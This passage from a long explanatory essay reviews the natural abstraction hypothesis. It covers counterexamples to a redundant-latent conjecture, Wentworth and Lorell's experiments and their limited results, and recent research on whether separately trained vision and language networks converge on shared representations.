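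With no errors, the answer is again the common part, but the conjecture fails in the approximate case. A commenter gave an informal counterexample soon after the post appeared. It uses n independent coins, each with its own record that is wrong 1% of the time. X1 is all the coins and X2 is all the records. Any single coin is then a redundant latent with an error of 0.08 bits. Ω has to contain most of the information about every coin. But each coin and its record have no common part, so revealing anything about them introduces some redundancy error, and these errors add up over the n independent pairs. With enough coins, Ω's error exceeds any fixed multiple of 0.08 bits. The commenter had not proved that the error per coin is always positive, but the argument appears to be correct.

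Grisha Pochuev later posted a cleaner counterexample with a written proof and code. In it, X1 is a string of n random bits, and X2 is a copy of X1 that is entirely erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redundant latent with an error of ε bits. The whole string contains every such latent, but its error is nε bits. Pochuev showed that, for any fixed constants, no choice of Ω satisfies the conditions.

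This example is less damaging than nε suggests, because X2 is a better candidate for Ω than the string. By the definition of redundancy, X1 adds at most ε bits about any redundant latent once X2 is known, so X2 always contains enough information about the latent. X2's only error is that whether an erasure happened can't be determined from the string. If erasures have a chance of one in a million and the string has 1,000 bits, this error is about 21 times ε, compared with 1,000 times ε for the whole string. The factor of 21 grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so Pochuev's example doesn't rule out a slightly weaker theorem. The example with many coins does, because its error grows in proportion to the number of coins while ε stays the same.

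The commenter who proposed the coins suggested letting Ω's allowed error grow with the amount of shared information it contains, which would make the conjecture plausible again. Under their terms, Wentworth and Lorell may choose to pay partially for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it rules out similar theorems. They had hoped to use maximal redundant latents in a new version of the Telephone Theorem and to make natural latents easier to compute. Both uses would now need a revised conjecture.

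## The planned experiments and what was run

When Wentworth announced his testing project in April 2021, the tools he needed didn't exist, so *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* is largely about how to build them.

### The 2021 plan

He proposed one kind of experiment for each of his three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Planned experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how many numbers summarize what is relevant far away | The summary is nearly as large as the system |
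| Human-compatibility | Run the same kind of simulation and compare the summaries with human concepts | The summaries match nothing people recognize |
| Convergence | Train a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for them inside it | Successful models use other concepts, or each use different ones |

The last column is inferred from the claims. Wentworth didn't spell these results out, and a LessWrong reviewer complained that the post left it unclear what would count as success or failure. Even the abstractability test has no obvious threshold for passing. One commenter pointed out that a few numbers predict most of what a box of gas will do, but checking for air currents would improve the prediction a little, and more measurements would improve it a little further. The commenter suggested asking how much each additional number adds.

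Wentworth planned to train a variety of models in different environments, see which abstractions they learned, and turn the patterns into theorems, which would suggest further experiments. He ultimately wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a system that provably learns all the learnable abstractions in its environment and displays them in a standard form. He would then test the hypothesis by pointing the thermometer at the real world and seeing whether people recognized the output.

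### Why direct computation fails

Both simulation experiments depend on calculating what one part of a system reveals about distant parts. The direct method is to average over everything in between. If each component in between has ten possible states, each one multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so an exact average over 100 components covers 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

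The problem is "#P-complete" in general, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which even finding one may be infeasible. Particular cases can be manageable, but Wentworth concluded that he would need approximations from the start. Storing the answer is also difficult, as in his example of the patches of wood in a chair. He could not avoid the problem by studying small systems, because abstraction involves discarding most of the detail in large ones.

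### The linear experiments

Nine days after announcing the plan, Wentworth published *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), which gives a method for systems where each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus normally distributed noise. For these systems, the whole calculation reduces to standard matrix operations. He expected them to approximate any system that changes smoothly and contains little uncertainty.

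Let X be the list of variables in one region and Y the list in a distant one, all measured from their averages. The best prediction of Y from X is

E[Y|X] = Σ_YX · Σ_XX⁻¹ · X,

where Σ_YX is the table of covariances between the two regions and Σ_XX the table of covariances within the first. The uncertainty that remains about Y is the same whatever the value of X, so this prediction contains everything that X reveals. The size of the summary is the rank of Σ_YX, meaning the number of independent patterns in the table. Suppose each region has 100 variables and all influence between them passes through three variables in the middle. The table has 10,000 entries, but its rank is at most three, so three weighted sums of X are enough.

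Real influences rarely pass through such a clean bottleneck, so one looks instead at the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern. A few large values followed by a steep drop indicate a short summary. Wentworth's slides, titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* like his 2020 post, list the first four values in one example as roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001.

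The drop is very steep, but covariances depend on the units. Dividing each of two perfectly correlated variables by a thousand makes their covariance a million times smaller without changing their mutual information. So a pattern with a small singular value can still carry a lot of information.

Wentworth applied the linear method to randomly generated networks and got a working proof of concept, showing that the calculation could be done. The result provided little evidence about the world because a random network isn't a model of anything in particular.

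Wentworth next planned to extend the method to chaotic systems, which matter because he thinks chaos erases most detail. He hoped to treat a system as linear within each small region of its possible states, measure how quickly nearby trajectories diverge there, and work out which information would survive. By September 2021 he had given up on this, as he explained in his update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

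Looking at a small region isn't enough to tell whether a system is chaotic. Suppose someone measures a number as 0.300, to within 0.0005, and doubles it 20 times. The result is about 314,573, give or take 524, an error of less than 0.2%. Now suppose they discard the whole-number part after each doubling. The possible results wrap around the interval from 0 to 1 about a thousand times, so the original measurement is practically useless for predicting the final number. On almost any small interval the two rules are identical, since both double distances. The information is lost in the wrapping, which a linear approximation leaves out.

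Wentworth had wanted a fast cycle of engineering, experiment and theory. Without the linear method he had nothing promising to build or run, so he went back to theory. He reasoned that abstractions must have compact representations, because brains handle them without exponentially large memories. Statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with huge numbers of particles, already has compact descriptions of chaotic systems, so he tried to generalize its tools. This led to the Telephone Theorem, which replaces averages that are impossible to compute with equations to solve, and to the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem.

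### Deadlines and unpublished results

In the September 2021 update, Wentworth felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that would take in a detailed simulation and output its natural abstractions. In December 2021 he described the thermometer again in *The Plan*, the first of a yearly series on his research strategy. He expected most of the work to go into crossing the "theory-practice gap", and hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by mid-2022.

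That "basically didn't happen", he wrote in *The Plan* (2022). He did report two experiments in one line each.

Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The game is an attractive test because people have already named its recurring patterns, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and a working method should presumably find them. The attempts basically failed. Without a write-up, outsiders can't tell whether the algorithm was poor, the definition was wrong, or the Game of Life has no abstractions of the expected kind.

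In the second experiment, Wentworth looked for "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, and reported that this worked quite well. He later explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that he had been satisfied if changing the network's internal variables moved anything in the image in a natural way. That is a low bar, because many ways of adjusting an image generator might produce smooth, plausible changes, and he published no comparison with them.

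Wentworth said that he had learned what he needed for the moment from the two experiments he had done, and that the next ones had to wait for better theory. Lack of time was not the reason, since each experiment took a few days or at most a couple of weeks. He acknowledged that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet very worried. His next step was to implement algorithms based on the claim that abstractions have an exponential form. By March 2023 he had found that his proof of that claim was wrong.

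### The complaint about few experiments

Lang, Jenner and Chan published *Natural Abstractions* that month, almost two years after the project announcement. They were worried that nobody had yet run a major test, since testing was the original reason for developing the theory. In April, September and December of 2021, Wentworth had seemed to expect experiments soon. The reviewers accepted that some experiments need theory first. But researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already gathering evidence on whether different systems learn similar concepts, and the reviewers weren't sure that Wentworth's project was any closer to a major test than at the start.

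Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form he could show to others. He said it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing when it tested the details he was still working out. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and was not trying to persuade sceptics.

This approach is reasonable for exploring, but less so for testing a hypothesis he hoped others would build on. The linear work partly supports his choice, since more experiments on linear systems would have taught him little about chaotic ones. But two years in, most of the project's experimental evidence consisted of results that nobody else could check, and even a short account of the Game of Life failure would have been useful.

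Lang, Jenner and Chan also sketched an experiment that they thought somebody could run without waiting for more theory. It uses the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as the observables and has four steps:

1. Train a model that assigns a probability to every possible image.
2. Start with a latent that is a complete copy of the image. The pixels are trivially independent given this latent.
3. Train the latent to have as little entropy as possible, with a penalty whenever a pixel still depends on the other pixels given the latent.
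4. Look at what the latent still contains.

They hoped that the latent would record which digit the image shows, plus something about the handwriting. If you know that an image shows a six, you can learn little more about the bottom half from the top half, apart from the writer's style. As a further check, one could repeat the experiment with only sixes, and the latent should then record only style.

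The second part of the experiment tests redundancy by resampling the image one pixel at a time, conditional on all the others. Ideally, the image would turn into a cleaned-up version of the same digit in the same style, and the information that survived would match the latent from the first part. That would support Wentworth's claim that his definitions pick out the same information.

The results could count against the definitions in several ways. For example, the latent might keep a lot of pixel-level detail, or the digit might vanish under resampling as quickly as the detail does. The experimenter would have to choose when to stop resampling, because if the model gives every image some probability, endless resampling eventually erases everything, as it does with any finite number of coin tosses. A useful test would therefore check whether the digit lasts much longer than the exact position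 of each stroke.

Lang, Jenner and Chan listed other problems themselves. The trained model might give high probability to images that don't look like digits, and keeping track of 784 separate dependence penalties might be impractical. The latent might also contain the right information in a form nobody could read, which would be hard to distinguish from failure. They offered the idea as a starting point for a better design. Wentworth said he loved it, and compared it to the simple checks based on information at a distance that he had run on MNIST networks the previous summer. He doesn't report running their version in his later yearly updates.

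### From toy systems to an image editor

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell were checking their ideas mostly by talking through awkward cases, such as a solid object that one simulation represents as connected particles and another as a grid of small cubes that light up where the object is. A theory of abstraction presumably has to find the same object in both. When an idea seemed workable, they spent a few days coding a toy version. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) mentions tests in the Game of Life, in an Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours) and in equations for chemicals that react and spread. He gave no results for any of these.

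He did describe one older test with a clear outcome, on the related problem of finding an agent's model of the world inside a physical system. He took equations that biologists had developed for how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards food, and searched them for a simple probabilistic model in which several observations are independent given one hidden cause. The search was tractable because it reduced to linear equations, but the answer was extremely unstable numerically because the definition left too much open to determine a single embedded model. Wentworth concluded that his definition omitted constraints that people take for granted, such as the requirement that variables in an agent's model correspond to things in its environment.

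Wentworth and Lorell's most ambitious attempt began in late 2023 and lasted three or four months. They tried to build an image editor on top of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by finding natural latents inside the network and letting users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, these edits should feel like direct changes to the things in the picture. The two researchers took the easiest and crudest option at each step, hoping that it would work or that the way it failed would be informative.

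The project did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. A year later, Wentworth called it "a pretty major mistake". He judged the results to be about as good as those of his 2022 experiment on digits, but this project aimed to do things like move one person's head, so the same level of performance was a failure.

Because they used so many shortcuts, the failure is only weak evidence against the theory. A success would also have been hard to interpret without a comparison. In a better test, people would have rated edits based on natural latents and edits based on other variables in the same network, without knowing which was which. If they found both kinds of edit equally natural, that would count against the claim that natural latents correspond to human concepts.

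The pair then spent several weeks in 2024 on fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids at several scales usually have to choose by hand which summaries to pass from the small scale to the large, and a method that computed natural latents could in principle find those summaries automatically. This would be an unusually good test, because one could measure whether the resulting simulator was more accurate for the same computing power. They got no notable results. At the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, but the next yearly update contains no result from it.

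Wentworth prefers images to text because he wants to start from data close to the physical world. Several readers objected that text is cleaner and maps more directly onto human concepts, but that direct mapping is a drawback in a test of human-compatibility. A model trained on text could learn the concept "tree" from the way people use the word, so finding the concept in the model wouldn't show that the structure of the physical world leads different minds to it. Captioned images have the same problem to a lesser degree.

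In *The Plan* (2025), published on 31 December, Wentworth wrote that his and Lorell's main focus had moved on from natural latents. One of the two approaches he outlined is close to the convergence experiment of 2021: training networks of several designs on images or video of real physical systems and looking for similarities in what they represent and how. He first wants a general law for how patterns in the data become structures in a network, ideally one that researchers could apply without already knowing the patterns. Finding that networks of different designs represent the same systems in unrelated ways would count against convergence. He called this area wide open and reported no new experiment, though machine-learning researchers have made many similar comparisons.

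### Searching data for triples

Natural latents tolerate approximation, so in principle researchers can look for them in ordinary datasets. The most concrete proposal is the search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. For variables A, B and C, this means checking that

I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A)

are all small compared with the information that the variables share. A dataset with 1,000 variables contains about 166 million triples, which is a lot but well within a computer's reach.

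Suppose three people record the result of a hidden coin toss, and each makes a mistake 1% of the time. Any two of the records share 0.86 bits of information, but only 0.04 bits once the third is known. The triple passes the test, so the search has detected the coin without anyone measuring it directly. If each person makes a mistake 10% of the time, two records share 0.32 bits, and 0.09 bits remain once the third is known. More than a quarter of the shared information is left, so the triple fails any strict version of the test. The coin fully explains why the records agree in both cases, but the search detects it only when each record alone almost determines the result of the toss.

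A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The variables might also need grouping first, as die rolls do, and the number of ways to group them grows exponentially. Allowing every grouping would bring back the problem that stopped the direct computations in 2021.

Positive results can also mislead. A weather dataset that lists the temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin contains a perfect but trivial triple, and among 166 million triples some will pass by chance if the dataset is small. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the latents behind the triples with concepts that people or trained models use. Few matches would count against the claim that minds use natural latents. If triples were rare even among sensibly grouped and strongly related variables, natural latents would be less common in the world than the theory requires.

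Wentworth and Lorell planned such a search in August 2025, before their proof about deterministic latents failed, and the December update contains no results from one. The bound in Lorell's 2026 proof is too loose to help much here. For the three records with 1% errors, the three quantities above add up to 0.12 bits, so with the proved constant of 96, the bound on the deterministic latent's total error is nearly 12 bits. Using one of the records as the latent gives an error of 0.14 bits. A researcher could therefore start with simple candidates like this one and measure their errors instead of relying on the theorem.

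A different prediction comes from *Gaussian Natural Latents*, a post about jointly normal variables. With a fixed limit on the error, the best latent keeps the strongly shared components of a concept and drops the weak ones entirely. Correlations between observers usually weaken with distance, so as two observers move apart, the concept they share should lose its components one at a time. One could test this by training models on data from increasingly distant parts of a simulation and counting the components they still share. If all the components faded together, the prediction would be wrong. The hypothesis might still be true, because the prediction comes from what the post calls the "easy toy case", and the real world is not even approximately Gaussian.

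## Do converging neural networks support the hypothesis?

Machine-learning researchers have compared separately trained networks for over a decade, mostly without mentioning Wentworth's hypothesis. Some early results showed that networks trained on different collections of photographs could have largely interchangeable early layers, but other comparisons varied a lot with the training conditions and the measure of similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the question prominent again by proposing that networks with different training goals and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

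This is close to the universality hypothesis but seems to have arisen independently. Huh and colleagues don't cite Wentworth. They trace the idea to Plato's cave, to the view in philosophy of science that successive theories approach the truth, and to an earlier suggestion in machine learning that all successful networks are alike.

### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. The numbers in one network's list have no fixed relation to those in another's, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together. For each item, they found the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the fraction the two sets shared. The alignment score is the average of these fractions.

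Suppose a vision model sees five pictures, a language model reads their captions, and k is 1:

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Poodle | 0 |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | 1 |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | 1 |
| Taxi | School bus | School bus | 1 |
| School bus | Taxi | Taxi | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, given by k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items.

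In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. The models that performed well on more of 19 standard image tasks resembled one another more. The collection was less varied than its size suggests, since 60 of the models used one of two standard designs and were trained in similar ways on different sets of images.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Since nobody knew which layers should match, Huh and colleagues tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16. At that score, an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both networks, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues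 left open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to be explained.

They suggested three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also analysed an idealized learner that is trained to recognize which events tend to occur together. The similarity it assigns to two events a and b approaches

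log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

plus a constant. If each event happens 10% of the time and both happen together 5% of the time, this is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The answer is the same whether the learner sees the events as pictures or as sentences, provided each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Real pictures and sentences aren't like this. As the paper acknowledges, no caption fully conveys a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

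### Correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Some measures rise by chance when each item's list of numbers is long compared with the number of items. Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers makes this worse, because two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could match by chance and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

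To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and reran the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They set zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement still scored 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all items, near and far. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them or in the overall layout.

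In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this comparison changed two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links two networks shared. Agreement on these links remained after the correction and generally rose with the models' capacity. When they also required the links to have matching lengths, agreement fell and the upward trend flattened.

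The loss of agreement on distances weakens the Platonic Representation Hypothesis more than Wentworth's hypothesis. Huh and colleagues described models as measuring distance in increasingly similar ways. The definition of natural latents doesn't involve distances, and one agent's latent can be a function of another's even if the two agents space their concepts differently.

### Fifteen million pictures

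Another problem is that 1,024 items is a small set. In the example with five pictures, the taxi and the school bus match mainly because nothing else is closer to either of them. With thousands of street scenes added, the vision model might pair the taxi with another car at the same angle, and the language model might pair it with a caption about the same make of car.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and an OpenLLaMA language model. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so larger sets don't always bring the score close to zero. The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give, but most of the remaining matches in the paper's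 examples were near-duplicate images that the filter had missed.

The score stayed stable when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared for each item, grew to 1% of the set. With 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours each, so the score measures agreement on broad categories. The original test was about equally coarse, since it compared ten neighbours out of 1,024.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. When they measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning, alignment with DINOv2 levelled off among models stronger than those in the original study. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language prediction and common sense.

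Poor captions might explain some of the gap between vision and language, so Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of images by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. However, within single categories, where only details distinguish the images, agreement reached 77–85% of the level for vision models, which complicates that conclusion.

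Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in November with *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, which tested 21 language models on several sets of captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its alignment with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after another model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. So the trend does continue in newer models when the captions are good. However, performance on mathematics problems had no significant correlation with alignment.

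Better captions raised the scores too, though not to the level of two models of the same kind.

| Comparison (k = 10) | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Vision and language, Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | up to 0.16 |
| Vision and language with good captions, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Two vision or two language models, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | about 0.5 |
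| Vision and language, Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 |

Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items throughout, so their results restore the trend for broad categories but do not answer the objection about fine detail. Koepke and colleagues accept that vision and language models share broad categories.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same items in nearly the same shape, we should be able to line up the shapes without knowing which items correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that does this for text encoders, which are networks that turn passages into lists of numbers. It learns to translate one encoder's lists into another's without training on any passage encoded by both. In one test with 8,192 candidates, the translated list was closest to the correct passage's list 99% of the time. Without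 translation, the correct passage ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance.

This is much more impressive than sharing 1.6 neighbours out of ten, and shows that two encoders can have nearly the same information in a form that a fairly simple system can translate. But both encoders learned from human text, and the test passages came from the same dataset as the translator's training passages.

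Results for pictures and text are weaker. Researchers have matched vision models to language models without paired examples and used the match to classify photographs. On a test with 100 categories, the best published method with language models of up to 8 billion parameters ranked the correct category in the top five 56% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) raised this to 64% with a much smaller text model. Koepke and colleagues object that such matching works in restricted settings with a limited number of categories but doesn't scale to realistic data.

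Comparisons with brains are harder to interpret. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that artificial networks and brains respond to images in similar ways, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives some predictions from their hypothesis. If brains also approximate the ideal representation, larger models should resemble brain activity more closely than smaller ones, and models trained on both pictures and text should resemble it more closely than models trained on only one. Even if all this is true, it is limited evidence about minds in general, because language models learn from text that human brains produced and some resemblance would be unsurprising.

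### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved that exact convergence happens in one simple kind of network, the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of adjustable weights. They consider two such networks, which can differ in depth and width, and place each between two fixed layers that stand for the rest of a larger system. Both networks learn the same labels from the same data, but each receives the data through its own reversible linear transformation, a crude model of perceiving the same world through different senses.

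The theorem is that every layer of one network ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale. This is surprising because almost all weights that fit the data perfectly lack this property.

Suppose a two-layer network must output two independent, equally variable features, the first at strength 9 and the second at strength 1. The middle of the network can carry them at strengths 9 and 1, and the final layer can pass them on unchanged. Alternatively, the middle can carry both at strength 1, and the final layer can multiply the first by 9. Both versions produce the same outputs, but with different distances between items in the middle of the network.

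Ziyin and Chuang's explanation of what breaks the tie is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps based on random samples. According to an established approximation, this method minimizes

average error + η · (average squared size of the gradient),

where η is the step size and the gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment that each example calls for. In the example with two features and equally noisy labels, the extra term is smallest when the middle of the network carries the features in the ratio 3 to 1, the square roots of the required strengths. The strengths at which the features arrive make no difference to this ratio, so two networks with different inputs settle on the same arrangement.

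The proof depends on this tie-break, and Ziyin and Chuang list six ways it can fail:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a different solution.
- Perfectly smooth training, without discrete steps, leaves the result dependent on the starting weights.
- The two networks learn differently transformed labels.
- Training stops at a solution that isn't the best one.
- Each network's inputs contain information that the other's lack.
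- The shared solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training with finite steps can't settle there.

Weight decay can easily break the result. If it is the only tie-break, a network that receives both features at strength 1 still carries them in the ratio 3 to 1, but one that receives the second feature nine times as strongly carries them in the ratio 1 to 1. Real networks often train with weight decay, and photographs and captions always contain different information. Ziyin and Chuang note that real models have CKA scores of around 0.2, whereas the theorem would give 1.

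The theorem also gives little support to the idea that convergence comes from natural abstractions. It holds for any linear relationship between inputs and labels, even when no part of the input is redundant with another. The training algorithm alone produces the agreement, so two networks can converge perfectly in a world that has no natural latents.

### What training treats as the same

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem is about networks that learn to give both inputs in a pair similar representations, with a further requirement that stops them from giving every input the same one. Under the theorem, if a network for pictures and a network for text both learn from pairs that relate the same states of the world, they will learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that every picture or sentence fully determines the state it shows or describes, that training finds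 the best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from rotations.

The choice of pairs strongly affects what a network learns. Two people's captions of the same photograph share little besides the scene. Two fragments of one caption also share the writer's choice of words, so training on fragments encourages a network to record the wording, which no vision model can match. Balestriero and LeCun show that ordinary language models learn from pairs of the second kind, the beginning of a document and its continuation.

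Their experiments support this account. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on separate descriptions of the same scenes, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for the best ordinary language model they tried, which has 72 billion parameters. On the same collection of text, training on separate descriptions needed 42 times fewer samples than ordinary language modelling to reach the same alignment. Balestriero and LeCun's claim that the hypothesis is now a theorem is true of their idealized setting, but their best text model still shares fewer than two of ten neighbours with DINOv2.

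### From similar geometry to shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell open *Natural Latents* with this kind of evidence as motivation. They cite Huh and colleagues, and the success of merging separately trained networks, as signs that modern networks largely converge on common representations. They add Wentworth's point about babies learning words and the human-interpretable concepts that researchers find inside networks, and conclude that there is "ample empirical evidence of a high degree of convergence". Their theorems don't depend on this evidence. Their summary is stronger than the findings of Huh and colleagues, who reported similar but not identical representations and left open how to interpret their alignment score of 0.16.

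The first of several steps from these measurements to natural latents is to show that networks with similar geometry also share concepts. The two gear-watchers, one tracking speed and temperature and the other tracking mixtures of them, had no concepts in common. Yet if the first measures temperature in hundreds of kelvin, the second's numbers are a slightly enlarged copy of the first's, rotated or reflected. Every item therefore has the same neighbours for both watchers, and their alignment score is a perfect 1. Shared-neighbour scores and CKA are designed to be unaffected by rotation, and both convergence theorems hold only up to a rotation. At best, these scores and theorems support the claim that networks keep similar information. They are not evidence about whether concepts are discrete.

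Evidence about individual neurons is more relevant to discreteness. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns across a range of vision models. If networks used arbitrary mixtures, such matches should be rare. But the study compared only vision models, and a few matching units don't show that most of a network's concepts match.

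*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that finding similar structures inside two models is not enough to establish what those structures represent. For example, two networks might both respond to dogs and to foxes at dusk because their training photographs led them to confuse the two. Their geometry would match, but it would be unclear whether either had the concept "dog".

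Low scores are just as hard to interpret. If one network gives more weight to differences in colour and another to differences in shape, the same item will have different neighbours in each, even if both networks record both properties perfectly. Earlier researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map and got good answers to questions about pictures. The sharp fall in scores at 15 million items therefore shows that the two kinds of model arrange details differently, but not that one kind lacks concepts the other has.

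### Do the shared parts satisfy the conditions?

A concept that two networks share is a natural latent only if it also satisfies mediation and redundancy, and alignment scores measure neither. The networks could share a fact that only one corner of a photograph reveals, which would violate redundancy. They could also share too little to explain why the parts of a photograph are correlated, which would violate mediation.

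A direct test would split each photograph into two halves and find a component that a vision model and a language model both represent. The researcher would then estimate how many bits of information the halves still share once that component is known, and how uncertain the component remains when only one half is seen. If either number were large compared with the information the halves originally shared, the component the networks have in common would not be a natural latent.

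Balestriero and LeCun's setting is closer to the theory than the similarity scores are. If both members of every training pair show exactly the same scene, each is enough to identify the scene, and their other details are independent, then the scene is an exact natural latent over the pair. Under Balestriero and LeCun's assumptions, a network with room to represent every scene separately would learn this latent and discard everything else. This may explain why separate descriptions of one scene produce better alignment than fragments of one caption. But the natural latent is part of the setup, and real captions usually leave out much of the scene.

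The distinction between broad categories and fine details also fits the redundant information hypothesis fairly well. A picture of a taxi and its caption both show that there is a taxi, but the exact angle is only in the picture and the choice of words is only in the caption. The hypothesis would predict that the two models share the information found in both. This is weak evidence, however, because almost any theory would predict this overlap.

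### The shared-data explanation

Networks might also agree because people selected their training data. Photographers choose subjects that interest them, and writers describe those subjects in words that divide the world into human categories. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Architecture could contribute too, since Huh and colleagues compared vision and language using only transformers, the design behind most modern language models. They also warn that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that available hardware favours certain designs.

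Alignment also depends on the test data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and its inputs, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment by themselves. In Herbst and colleagues' results, for example, the same language models showed a stronger or weaker trend depending on which captions they were given.

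Shared data alone doesn't explain some findings. Huh and colleagues took small photographs and counted which colours appeared within four pixels of each other. From these counts alone they reconstructed a map of colours that roughly matches human perception, and language models gave a similar map from text. People chose what to photograph, but it is hard to see how their choices would put orange between red and yellow. Balestriero and LeCun also got very different alignment scores from the same texts by changing only what the network learned to treat as the same. Shared data can't fully explain that difference, although people wrote the descriptions that worked best.

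Most of the other evidence fits both explanations. For example, Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data don't align. We would expect this if people had put the common structure into the data, but also if the structure came from the world, because unrelated data wouldn't give the models a common world to learn about.

Wentworth's idea of comparing networks of different designs trained on physical systems could distinguish between the two explanations, as long as nobody had selected or described the data. One network might receive images of a fluid, and another might receive pressure readings from different runs of the same kind of system. If they developed concepts that translate into each other, human choices in the training data could not be the reason. A further control, based on Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, would be to train the same networks on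 artificial data with no redundancy. If they converged just as strongly on that data, the cause would probably be the training method.

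## Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Even data that nobody selected reaches a network through some sensor, and the network learns from it under some training goal. Several critics argue that choices like these, rather than the world, determine which concepts a mind forms.

### Choosing the variables

All the definitions of natural abstraction start from a system that someone has already divided into variables. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan used two particles on a line to show how much the division can matter. Either both particles have positive positions or both have negative ones, so their positions share information.

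Suppose the two particles have equal mass. Both sit near +10 cm or both sit near −10 cm, with equal probability, and each jitters independently by about 1 cm. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on. Given the side, one particle's position doesn't help predict the other's. The side is therefore a natural latent, and it carries one bit of information.

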